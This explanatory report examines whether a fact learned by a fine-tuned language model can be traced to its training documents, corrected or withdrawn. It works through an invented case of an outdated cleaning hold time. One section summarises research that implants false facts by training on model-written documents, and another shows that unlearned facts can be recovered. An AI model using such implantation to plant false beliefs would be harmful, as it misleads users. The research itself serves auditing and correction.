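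Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer open models and found a way to reduce it. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on facts the model had known. Their alternative, self-distillation, starts by training the model briefly on known facts and saving a frozen copy. Further training then penalizes the model whenever its output probabilities drift from the copy's. This reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning.

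Kaplan and colleagues found that training a model on new facts can cause false answers because the new facts interfere with old ones about similar-looking names. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, the model might say that Milan is there too. If training on unfamiliar facts had instead taught the model to guess, as an earlier explanation held, accuracy should have dropped by similar amounts in both cases. A drug maker would probably do more damage by training on thousands of new product names that resemble existing medicines than on thousands of vessel numbers.

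Self-distillation is recent, and the main tests used models of at most 8 billion weights. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a simpler remedy, mixing old facts back into the training data, only partly prevented the damage.

### What fine-tuning is good for

Fine-tuning has practical advantages, most of which do not depend on storing facts. One is speed. BMW's retrieval system for GPT-4o added ten tickets to every question, almost 4,000 tokens that a fine-tuned model would not have to process. Fine-tuned GPT-4o also answered questions about the manuals in 26 tokens on average, compared with 55 with retrieval and 166 for the base model. Short answers save money and time, but they leave little room for an exception about sticky products. The company must also pay to train and host its own version of the model, so the savings depend on how many questions people ask.

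A fine-tuned model can work on a handheld device in a part of the plant without a network. A small document index can run there as well, so offline use is a strong argument for fine-tuning only where memory is very tight. Training also needs less hardware than it used to. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, can be combined with compression to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single consumer graphics card.

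Tacit skill is a better reason to fine-tune, because no document contains it. An experienced supervisor who hears "How long can the vessel wait?" asks which vessel and what it held. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) describes training small models to ask such clarifying questions. One of them, Granite 4.0 Micro, rose from 56.8% to 89.7% on F1, which combines the share of its suggestions that were right with the share of the right ones it found. It scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given only instructions and missed more of the plausible meanings.

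The evidence on terminology is mixed. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) cites an assistant for chip designers, built by Liu and colleagues in 2023, that answered about 20% more accurately than the models it was based on. But fine-tuning alone did little on BMW's jargon-heavy tickets. Fine-tuning may help more inside a retrieval system, where the search has to match an operator's slang to the official term. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) found that several ways of fine-tuning the search and answering models all improved the answers by about the same amount.

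Format is the easiest thing to teach. In Kaplan's experiments, the models learned how to answer in the first one or two passes through the training data, before they learned many new facts. Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate the words in a text to each other, separated the two. The resulting model answered 95% of the familiar training questions correctly, learned only 1% of the new facts and kept nearly all of its old knowledge. The drug maker could use such training to make every answer give the limit, the exceptions and the revision number in the same order, and use retrieval to supply the 48-hour figure.

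## Can a fine-tuned answer be traced to a document?

Suppose the drug maker's assistant has no search or database lookup, only weights that the company fine-tuned in January. An inspector who asks where the 72 came from could be asking whether revision 6 was in the training set or whether it made the model answer 72. A good record can settle the first question with certainty, but no record can settle the second, because training adjusts the same weights for every example. The auditor has to estimate the effect of revision 6, a task that researchers call training-data attribution.

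### Retraining without the document

The exact test is to retrain the model without revision 6 and ask the question again. If the new model no longer answers 72, the answer depended on revision 6. An auditor with no particular document in mind would have to repeat this for each document in turn, which is called leave-one-out retraining.

If the training set holds 10,000 documents and one run takes two hours on a graphics processor rented at $3 an hour, retraining without each document in turn would take about 20,000 hours and $60,000. A company might pay that after a serious incident. But one run per document is not enough, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can yield different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a document's effect as a change in the distribution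 of outputs over many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. Removing each of 50 examples in turn, under 50 different random seeds, took 2,550 runs. Doing the same for 10,000 documents would take 500,050 runs, or about a million hours and $3 million.

Even then, the test might not single out any document. If the 72-hour limit also appears on a training slide and in a handover template, every model retrained with just one of these documents removed may still answer 72, because the others remain. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this failure to detect group effects among the objections to leave-one-out tests.

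An auditor who already suspects the outdated limit can do much better. They can train 50 models on the full set and 50 on the set without any of the texts that give 72 hours. The 100 runs take 200 hours and cost $600. If 48 of the first 50 models answer 72 hours and only 3 of the other 50 do, the outdated texts as a group almost certainly explain the answer.

This result describes models trained in the same way, not the particular model that answered the operator. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) shows how to test that model. If engineers fix the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other random choice, the same data always produces the same model. They can then retrain once without the texts to see what that model would have become. The company can do this only if it recorded those settings in January, and a supplier's fine-tuning service may not reveal them.

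### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining without retraining the model. Statisticians developed them decades ago, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning. The calculation starts from the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the right continuation a high probability. For the answer "72", the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all examples as low as possible.

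Now imagine giving one training example, z, slightly more weight in that average. The best weights shift a little, and so does the loss on the answer under investigation, q (the query). The rate at which the query's loss changes is the influence of z on q:

influence(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the example's gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number gives the rate at which the loss on z rises as that weight increases.
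- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from the example into a movement of the weights. They move a long way where the loss is nearly flat, and very little where moving would quickly make the model worse on its other examples.
- ∇L(q) is the query's gradient, which describes how the loss on "72" responds to each weight. The small ᵀ means that the calculation multiplies this list, entry by entry, with the movement of the weights and adds up the results.

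A negative influence means that more weight on z would lower the loss on "72", so z supports the answer. Removing z from a set of n examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/n.

In an invented model with a single weight, suppose the query's gradient is −2, the example's gradient is −0.5 and the Hessian is 4. The influence is −(−2) × ¼ × (−0.5) = −0.25. Removing the example from a set of 10,000 should raise the loss on "72" by 0.25 ÷ 10,000, or 0.000025. That change would be too small to distinguish from the random differences between training runs, which is why the exact test needs so many runs.

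Koh and Liang checked the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misread digit, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the changes after retraining.

The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neither assumption holds for large language models. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the loss is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others, and that training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Engineers can add a small constant to the Hessian so that it has a usable inverse, but this changes what the score measures. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites work by Bae and colleagues, who found that practical influence scores can follow a quantity that differs from leave-one-out retraining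 but is still meaningful.

The other obstacle is size. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it roughly or leave it out and compare only gradients. Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the calculation smaller, because it has to cover only the added weights.

MAGIC instead calculates influence through every step of a training run with fixed random choices. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on instructions. They removed random 1% portions of the training data and compared the predicted losses with those of models retrained without that data. The correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Sindlinger and colleagues left such methods out of their tests because these scale poorly to many queries, but an auditor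 usually has only one answer to explain. MAGIC requires a training procedure whose results change smoothly as the data changes, and many standard procedures don't meet this condition.

### Does the most influential text state the fact?

Even a perfect influence score might not give auditors what they expect. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages, then looked for the sources of its answers to about 5,400 factual prompts. They compared their influence method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the model. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query and counts rare words more heavily.

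BM25, a word-search method, was better than TrackStar, an influence method, at finding passages that stated the fact. It placed one among its top ten results for 84.5% of the prompts, against 51.5% for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. When the researchers trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for BM25's.

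Many of the influential passages only shared a name with the fact or made a certain kind of answer more likely. For the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The influential passages and the passages that stated the fact overlapped more as models grew and trained longer, so the overlap may be greater in today's larger models. TrackStar found a supporting passage for only 28.5% of the model's wrong answers, and many of those answers turned out to be correct in another sense. The rest often looked like guesses from partial information. In the cleaning case, texts that give 72 hours for something else, such as sample storage, might therefore rank highly without being the source of the error.

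Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores against actual retraining. They trained one model with the sentences that carried a fact or grammatical pattern and one without, and confirmed that the model had learned the fact or pattern from those sentences. They then checked whether the influence methods found those sentences. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern itself. The models were small and trained from scratch on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so the test provides little direct evidence about a large model that has had brief fine-tuning.

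### Tests on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning should make tracing easier, because the auditor has only the company's examples to search. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on invented facts, so that they know the source for certain. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to measure fact tracing in this way. BM25 beat the methods that use the model's internals on real facts, but lost to them on invented facts with varied wording. One difficulty was saturation, where the base model already gives an answer before fine-tuning, so the new examples barely change the weights and leave almost no trace. The same problem would arise if the base model already tended to guess 72 hours.

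Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, examined why the methods fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 50 invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. The influence method TRAK recovered about 90% of the true sources with one document per fact, but under 10% with 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Documents that copied the form of the question but described something else reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. The drug maker's files have both problems, since the 72-hour limit appears in many places and other procedures give hold times in similar words.

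According to Yu and colleagues, the evidence is in a few tokens, such as "72", and the usual methods average these with the rest of the document. The standard loss makes this worse because it scales a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model is 99% sure of "72", that token counts for only a hundredth of its full value. Removing this factor and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the recovery rate of a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100% in one setting. Across six methods, the two changes added 35 to 72 percentage points. On real facts, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and then retraining lowered accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% before the changes.

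These are large gains, though the test made tracing easier in some ways. Each answer was a single token, and word search performed strongly throughout because the invented names were distinctive. The best number of tokens to keep varied by task, and an auditor has no known answers to use for tuning it.

The ranking of methods depends heavily on the test. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, then traced its harmful answers. When half the examples were harmful, the three influence methods ranked a harmful example first at least 92% of the time. When 8% were harmful, the best of the three did so 7% of the time. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts scored 98%, but this approach did poorly on Yu's invented facts, perhaps because a whole category of text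 is easier to recognize than one fact. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, replaced names in the training facts to prevent matches on shared words. On Llama 3.1 8B, word search then found 31% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while comparing gradients and comparing representations each found 63%.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) came closest to reproducing an auditor's task. They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and look-alike versions with the key facts deleted or altered. The best of eleven search methods put a true source in its top ten for 37.3% of answers. A scoring model trained on answers with known sources reached 52.2%, which still left the true source off the list almost half the time. Four of the five question styles deliberately disguised the question, so an operator's plain question should be easier to trace.

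A company that wants to use such a method as evidence should first test it on its own material. It could add a few facts about invented vessels to a copy of the training set, fine-tune a test model on that copy, and see how often the method finds them.

### Matching text and training models to name sources

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of their training data. The system sorts the training text in advance so that it can look up any phrase quickly. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the rarest, and shows up to ten documents containing each. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

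Liu and colleagues warn that a text match does not show that a document caused the answer, and should not be treated as a citation. The phrase "72 hours" could occur in hundreds of company documents, most of them about something else, while an answer of "three days" would match none of the documents that say "72 hours". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness in program code, where renaming the variables broke up the matches, and on longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first.

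Developers can also train a model to cite its sources. Liu and colleagues mention that Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained models to cite documents from their pretraining data. The drug maker could add "cleaning procedure, revision 6" to every training answer about hold times. The citation would give the auditor something to check, but the model would generate it from its weights, just as it generates the 72, so it could attach the right number to the wrong document.

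### What a dataset register adds

A dataset register lists everything that went into a training run. It is the fine-tuning equivalent of the list of numbered paper copies, and it has to exist before the incident. The table shows invented entries for the cleaning procedure.

| Field | Entry | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| File and hash | Cleaning procedure, revision 6, with a code computed from the file's contents | Which exact text staff used, since any edit changes the code |
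| Approval | Signed by the quality unit, in force in January | Whether the text was valid when training took place |
| Derived examples | 14 question-answer pairs, written by a language model and checked by a named employee | Which training examples came from this text |
| Training run | Run 12, 14 January, with settings, random seed and order of examples | Whether engineers can repeat the run |
| Base model | Supplier, name and version | What the company started from |
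| Result | Hash of the finished weights | Whether the model in service came from run 12 |

The company should also keep the files, because a hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot recreate a lost one. Hohensinner and colleagues note that data sources change and earlier versions may become inaccessible. They also warn that training on text written by another model adds a second layer of unknown origins. This applies to the 14 question-answer pairs, one of which could give 72 even if the approved procedure gave 48.

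The register can prove that revision 6 was in the set and that revision 7 was not. If no file in the set mentions 72 hours or three days, the company's documents are an unlikely source, but they can't be ruled out, because models sometimes produce facts that no training text states. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Christoph and colleagues, who attribute this to common answers and related facts. A register can't show which of the listed texts produced an answer, or whether any of them did.

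Tracing also stops at the company's own data. The company can list the base model's name and version but not the undisclosed texts it was trained on. Even a supplier that calculated influence scores on its own data would have trouble explaining a particular answer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which covers models with up to 52 billion weights, cautions that its scores explain what a pretrained model is able to say, not why the finished assistant gave a particular response.

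### How far the auditor gets with the 72

Within an hour or so, the auditor could use the register to confirm that the model in service on 10 March came from run 12 and that its training set included revision 6 but not revision 7. A text search would find the other files that give the old limit, say 31 slides, templates and emails, but the auditor would have to read the matches because some would be about other things.

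Next, the auditor could put the operator's question to the base model many times. If it almost never answers 72 and the fine-tuned model almost always does, something in the fine-tuning made the difference. This comparison takes little work, but it is possible only while the supplier still offers that version of the base model. It can also mislead, because fine-tuning may have taught the model only to reply with a number instead of advising the operator to check the procedure. The number could still be the base model's guess.

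Retraining without the 32 texts would remove most of the remaining doubt and would cost a few hundred dollars at the prices assumed above. If the retrained models stop answering 72, the company's outdated material caused the error. If they still answer 72, the number probably came from the base model or from a guess, and the auditor cannot trace it further.

The auditor would have only influence scores to decide among the 32 texts, and these are least reliable when many documents repeat the same fact. A training slide might score higher than revision 6, but the auditor couldn't responsibly blame the slide's owner on that basis.

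## Can a fine-tuned fact be corrected or withdrawn?

The assistant has to give the next operator 48, whichever text taught it to answer 72. Staff can collect the paper copies of revision 6, but they can't take a page out of a fine-tuned model. The company can retrain from the base model, train the current model further, edit its weights, apply an unlearning method or, if it planned ahead and trained a separate module, remove that module.

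### Retraining from the base model

The most reliable repair is to fine-tune the original base model again on a corrected training set. The company takes the January model out of service, removes revision 6 and the 31 other files that repeat its limit from the training set, and adds revision 7 with new question-answer pairs. Files that give 72 hours for something else, such as sample storage, stay in.

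At the computing prices assumed earlier, the run costs $6. Most of the expense is staff time, because someone has to find every copy, check the new examples and retest the whole model, including answers unrelated to cleaning. A company that trains on thousands of rewritten versions of each passage, as Tang and colleagues did, must also replace every version that came from revision 6.

Retraining gives the company the best evidence available, because its dataset register can show that no text with the old limit went into the new run. Researchers use this kind of retrained model as the standard for judging methods that need less compute. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that even its own unlearning method fell short of that standard. Retraining can't rule out that the base model guesses 72 on its own, and it depends on the supplier still offering that base model. The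 company should also archive the January weights, because an inspector may want to put the operator's question to the model that answered it.

### Training further on the new fact

Engineers can instead continue training the January model on examples that say 48. This takes minutes, but nothing in the process removes the 72.

After a fact is corrected by fine-tuning, the old answer sometimes comes back when a question is reworded. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), Qwen3-4B still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded questions in one test set and 6.8% in another after one update with LoRA. After a series of updates, the old knowledge surfaced in 17.1% of cases. CoRSA, the paper's training method for preventing this, reduced the three figures to 1.3%, 2.2% and 7.7%.

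A model can also give the new answer and still confirm the old one. Davidson and colleagues then trained their models on sentences that gave new answers for the same invented facts but never said the old answers were wrong. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both. An operator who asks "The limit is 72 hours, right?" might therefore get a yes from a model that answers "48 hours" to the plain question. The company could add examples that explicitly reject 72 hours, though the researchers did not train on examples of that kind.

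Later training can damage the correction. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact as one repeated statement, the final model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46%. Whether an earlier fact survived depended on how they taught the facts that came after it, and the way they had taught the fact itself made no clear difference. The hold time could therefore fade because another team trained the model badly on something unrelated. Even with varied examples, the average score on a small set of general test questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the twenty updates.

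A model can also retain traces of a fact after it stops answering questions about it correctly. In 54 cases where O'Neill's models failed every question about an earlier fact, a sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the rise in log-probability that the original training had produced. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in small networks trained on artificial grammars. Retraining on the old data brought back rules that fine-tuning had suppressed, and it worked faster when the fine-tuning had been short. A short corrective run may therefore be the easiest kind to undo.

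If the 72 came from the base model's pretraining, correcting it is even harder. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that OLMo2-7B often gave outdated facts from pretraining, such as the name of the US president, even though its fine-tuning examples contained the current ones. A further round of pretraining made the current answers more likely.

### Editing the weights

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that rewrites one fact by calculation instead of further training. MEMIT followed in 2023 and can change thousands of facts at once. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains this two-stage approach.

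The first stage locates the fact. For the sentence "The uncleaned hold limit of vessel 12 is", researchers alter the model's internal representation of one token at one layer and watch how much the answer changes. The strongest effect usually comes from the last token of the subject, here "12", at one of a few layers. The second stage rewrites the fact. At that layer, a table of weights W turns the incoming list of numbers k into an output, Wk. The editor searches for an output m that would make the model continue with "48", and then changes W so that k produces m. In its simplest form, the smallest change that does this is

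Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

The formula also gives the edit's side effects. Any other input k′ uses the same table, so its output changes by (m − Wk) multiplied by (k·k′) ÷ (k·k). If k is (1, 0) and k′ is (0, 1), the output for k′ doesn't change. If k′ is (0.6, 0.8), it changes by 60% of the full edit. When vessel 13 has a similar representation to vessel 12, editing vessel 12's limit also partly changes the output for vessel 13, which helps if both have the same limit and does harm if they don't. Practical methods reduce these side effects by adding a term that penalizes changes to a sample of other facts.

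An edit needs one sentence and no training set, so it takes almost no effort, but it requires direct access to the weights, which a supplier's fine-tuning service may not provide.

Early tests mainly checked whether the model produced the new answer. Edits did well on that, but they do much worse on the logical consequences of the new fact. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 single edits on a benchmark of implied facts. MEMIT got 19% of the logical consequences right, and AlphaEdit, a successor that tries to confine the change to directions other facts don't use, got 21%. On questions that combined the new answer with a second fact, they scored 26% and 48%. On questions that identified the edited subject through another fact, such as an operator's question about "the vessel we use for the antacid", both scored zero.

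Liu, Xu and colleagues tested nine editing methods with even simpler prompt variations, making 2,000 edits per data set. After MEMIT had changed facts in Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of plain prompts in one data set, but also to 69.4% of prompts that ended in "is not". Unedited models may also mishandle such prompts, so a separate true-or-false test is more convincing. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but labeled a statement of the same fact true only 37.3% of the time.

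The old fact also survives in the edited model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts with ROME and MEMIT, for instance changing Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton. They then trained a single mask to find and switch off the weights that kept the edits in place, usually under 10% of the edited weights. On edits not used to train the mask, it restored the model's preference for the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases across three models. The edits had worked by producing an exaggerated signal that drew attention away from the original fact.

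Edits become less reliable when many are made together or when the model is trained further. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared 254 combinations of models, editing methods and fine-tuning. On one data set, MEMIT succeeded on 86% of edits to Llama 2 when it made 100 and on 49% when it made 10,000. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the same model gave the new answer 93% of the time, but fine-tuning it with LoRA on unrelated reasoning questions reduced this to 50%. Some combinations showed little loss, and the models are old, but a company that fine-tunes a model after editing it should expect to check every edit again.

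### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove material without replacing it. A common one is gradient ascent, which *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses in two of its tests. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted examples, so that the unwanted answer "72" becomes less likely. It doesn't specifically favor the replacement, "48", so the model may answer "96" or "three days" instead. The loss also has no upper limit, so engineers have to stop early or add a second set of examples whose answers must stay the same. Gradient ascent takes about as much computing as a short training run, but the company still has to list every text to forget, as it would for retraining.

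Much of the forgotten material can be recovered. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) brought back between 30.7% and 54.4% of it, across six methods, by emphasizing key words in the prompt. Further training can also restore it, even if the training text doesn't contain the forgotten fact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that examples in the same format about other subjects revived forgotten answers, while examples about the same subject in a different format did not. Earlier work had pointed to shared topic as the main cause. If format is the main cause, the drug maker could bring back the 72 by training on "How long may a filter housing stand uncleaned?" In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retrained models did not fully return to the original's level, and they fell further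 short when more had been unlearned.

In one variant, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts small adapters between the model's layers and trains only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. Engineers can undo a failed attempt by removing the adapters, but this also means the 72 is still in the original weights.

How much this matters depends on why the company wants the fact removed. Any recoverable trace of a patient's name would be a problem. An outdated cleaning limit does harm only if the model outputs it, so the company mainly needs to know whether ordinary questions or its own later training could bring it back.

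### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

Training can also implant a fact so thoroughly that arguing against it does not change the model's answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used three methods to give 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The methods were stating the fact persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights with AlphaEdit, and training on 40,000 model-written documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

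Prompting worked well on indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but the model often abandoned the false fact when challenged. Weight editing did poorly throughout. After training on documents, the model used the false fact in indirect tasks and usually defended it through four rounds of debate with another model. It mostly kept to the fact even when told that its training had included something false. It tended to abandon only facts that contradicted basic science, such as a new law of gravity. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever facts the prompt supplied, but they still gave in to repeated objections more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents per fact.

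A hold time of 48 hours is plausible, so thorough training should make the drug maker's model retain it, even when an operator insists that the limit has always been 72. But if the January training was thorough, the model will retain the 72 just as firmly, and an instruction in the prompt may not override it. Slocum's team added facts to a model it had not already trained on the subject. Replacing one implanted number with another could be harder.

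### Separate modules for separate documents

Withdrawal is simplest if the company trained a separate LoRA adapter, a file of added weights, for each document set. To withdraw the cleaning procedures, staff unload the adapter trained on them, which leaves the base model exactly as it was, and train a new one on revision 7.

At the finest level, each document has its own adapter. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) describes systems that retrieve the adapters suited to a question instead of passages of text, and notes that the adapters take up a lot of storage. Newer systems use a second network that generates an adapter from a document in a single step. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, point out that storing every adapter becomes impractical when documents keep arriving, and combine them into one adapter of fixed size.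 After the merge, staff can no longer remove revision 6 by deleting a file. They would have to merge the remaining documents' adapters again, so they would need to keep the individual adapters.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) builds data removal into the model itself. It adds seven modules to a public model, each trained separately on one collection, such as news, code or academic papers. A small router decides which modules process each token. No other part of the model is trained on a module's collection, so removing the module removes the data completely. Taking out the news module made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. The design loses little accuracy. A smaller version with four modules scored 47.8 on average, against 51.5 for a model trained on all the data together with twice the computing. However, each module took 50 billion tokens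 of training, so the method suits a publisher's archive better than a single cleaning procedure.

The guarantee covers a collection, but the same fact can appear in more than one. If the training department's slides went into another module, that module still contains the 72-hour figure after the cleaning module is removed. Withdrawing a fact completely therefore depends on the same list of copies as retraining does.

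Splitting knowledge up can also lower accuracy. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested small trained memories, called cartridges, that a frozen Llama 3.1 8B loads in place of documents. Loading eight at once lowered accuracy on questions about patient records by 26 points. About half of the loss came from duplicated start-of-text markers, which are easy to remove. Updating a cartridge with only new material took little training, but after 13 successive updates it was no better than one that was never updated. Mixing in half of the old training data kept it accurate with about half as much training as building a new one.

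Shepard also tried placing a correction next to an outdated memory, as a company might do until the next rebuild. When the correction included the question it answered, the model used it in more than nine in ten cases, compared with only one in ten for a bare labeled value. A company should therefore write "How long may a mixing vessel stand uncleaned? 48 hours" rather than "Hold time: 48 h". A false correction that included the question worked almost as well, so someone has to approve and control corrections like any other instruction.

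A related design stores the documents as text and trains only the connection to them. In *TokenMem* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model reads passages from a memory bank through a separate channel, and staff can delete a passage without retraining. But the model doesn't always follow a replacement passage. When passages contradicted what the models had learned, Qwen3-14B followed them about 84% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 28% to 41%.

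### A test plan for the new limit

Whichever repair the company chooses, it has to show that the model's answers reflect it. O'Neill's team tested each fact with a direct question, a paraphrase, a practical situation, a question that combined it with other knowledge, and a question that set it against the model's earlier belief. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) lists further checks, including whether the correction holds when the subject goes by another name and whether unrelated facts stay the same. A plan for the mixing vessels based on these checks might look as follows.

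| Group | Example | Right answer | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "How long may vessel 12 stand uncleaned?" | 48 hours | 20 vessels, five times each | All 100 correct |
| Paraphrases | "Max. hold time, mixing vessel:" or shop-floor slang | 48 hours | 300 wordings | No answer of 72; at most 3 that only refer the operator to the procedure |
| Implied, over the limit | "The batch ended on Monday at 20:00. May I clean on Thursday at 08:00?" (60 hours) | No | 60 cases between 49 and 72 hours | No answer of yes |
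| Implied, within the limit | "May I clean after 40 hours?" | Yes | 40 cases | At least 38 correct |
| Old answer | "It's always been 72, hasn't it?" | No, it is 48 | 60 questions, some with repeated objections | No confirmation of 72 |
| Controls, same number | "How long may a sample wait in storage?" | 72 hours | 20 questions | All correct |
| Controls, unrelated | Questions that the January model answered correctly | Unchanged | 180 questions | At least 177 correct |

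The marks are a matter of judgment, and here an answer of 72 counts as far worse than a refusal. The sizes follow from probability. If the true error rate were 1%, a model would get through 300 independent questions without an error only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Zero errors in 300 is therefore good evidence of a rate below 1%, while zero in 60 is good evidence only of a rate below about 5%. The company might want more than 60 cases over the limit, since errors on those leave residue in a vessel. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what operators ask, so the wordings should come from real logs where possible, and none should appear in the training set.

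The test includes cases within the limit because a model that always answers no would otherwise pass. The controls with the same number would catch a repair that replaced every 72 with 48. A person should read the answers, since a search for "72" would miss "three days". Reading all 760 answers at 20 seconds each takes a little over four hours.

Before trusting a pass, the company should run the same plan on the archived January model, which should fail the direct questions. If it doesn't, the plan can't detect the error that started the investigation. Staff have to run the plan again after any later fine-tuning.

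## Does a citation show where an answer came from?

Retrieval seems to spare the company most of this work, because the hold time stays in a document that staff can replace and the assistant can cite. The citation in "48 hours [cleaning procedure, revision 7]" is weaker evidence than the header of a printed page, although it looks as trustworthy. The header is part of the approved page, whereas the model or another program adds the citation to newly written text and can add the wrong one.

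### From document to citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, built a typical retrieval system. They split Wikipedia pages into 100-token chunks, added the page title to the start of each, and indexed them for word search with BM25. For each question, BM25 found 30 chunks, a slower program re-ranked them, and the best five went into the input of Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model predicted which chunks were relevant and which to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then rewrote it with citations.

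An auditor can lose track of an answer's source at any of these steps. A chunk of 100 tokens is about 75 words, so the 48-hour limit and the exception for sticky products may be in different chunks. The title identifies the document but not the revision, so a drug maker would also need to attach the revision number and effective date to each chunk.

Indexing can merge copies of the same passage. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed 464,067 duplicates from a collection of 973,367 passages but kept links to the originals. Without such links, an auditor could not tell whether a sentence came from the cleaning procedure or from a slide that repeated it. Their system also limited each document in the model's input to 900 characters. A citation can therefore point to a document whose crucial sentence never reached the model, so the log should keep the exact text that did.

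In the simplest design, the software numbers the passages and instructs the model to end each sentence with the number of its source. The model generates "[2]" the same way it generates the rest of the answer, by choosing likely tokens. Software can reject a "[7]" when there are only five passages, but it can't detect from the number alone that "[2]" should have been "[3]".

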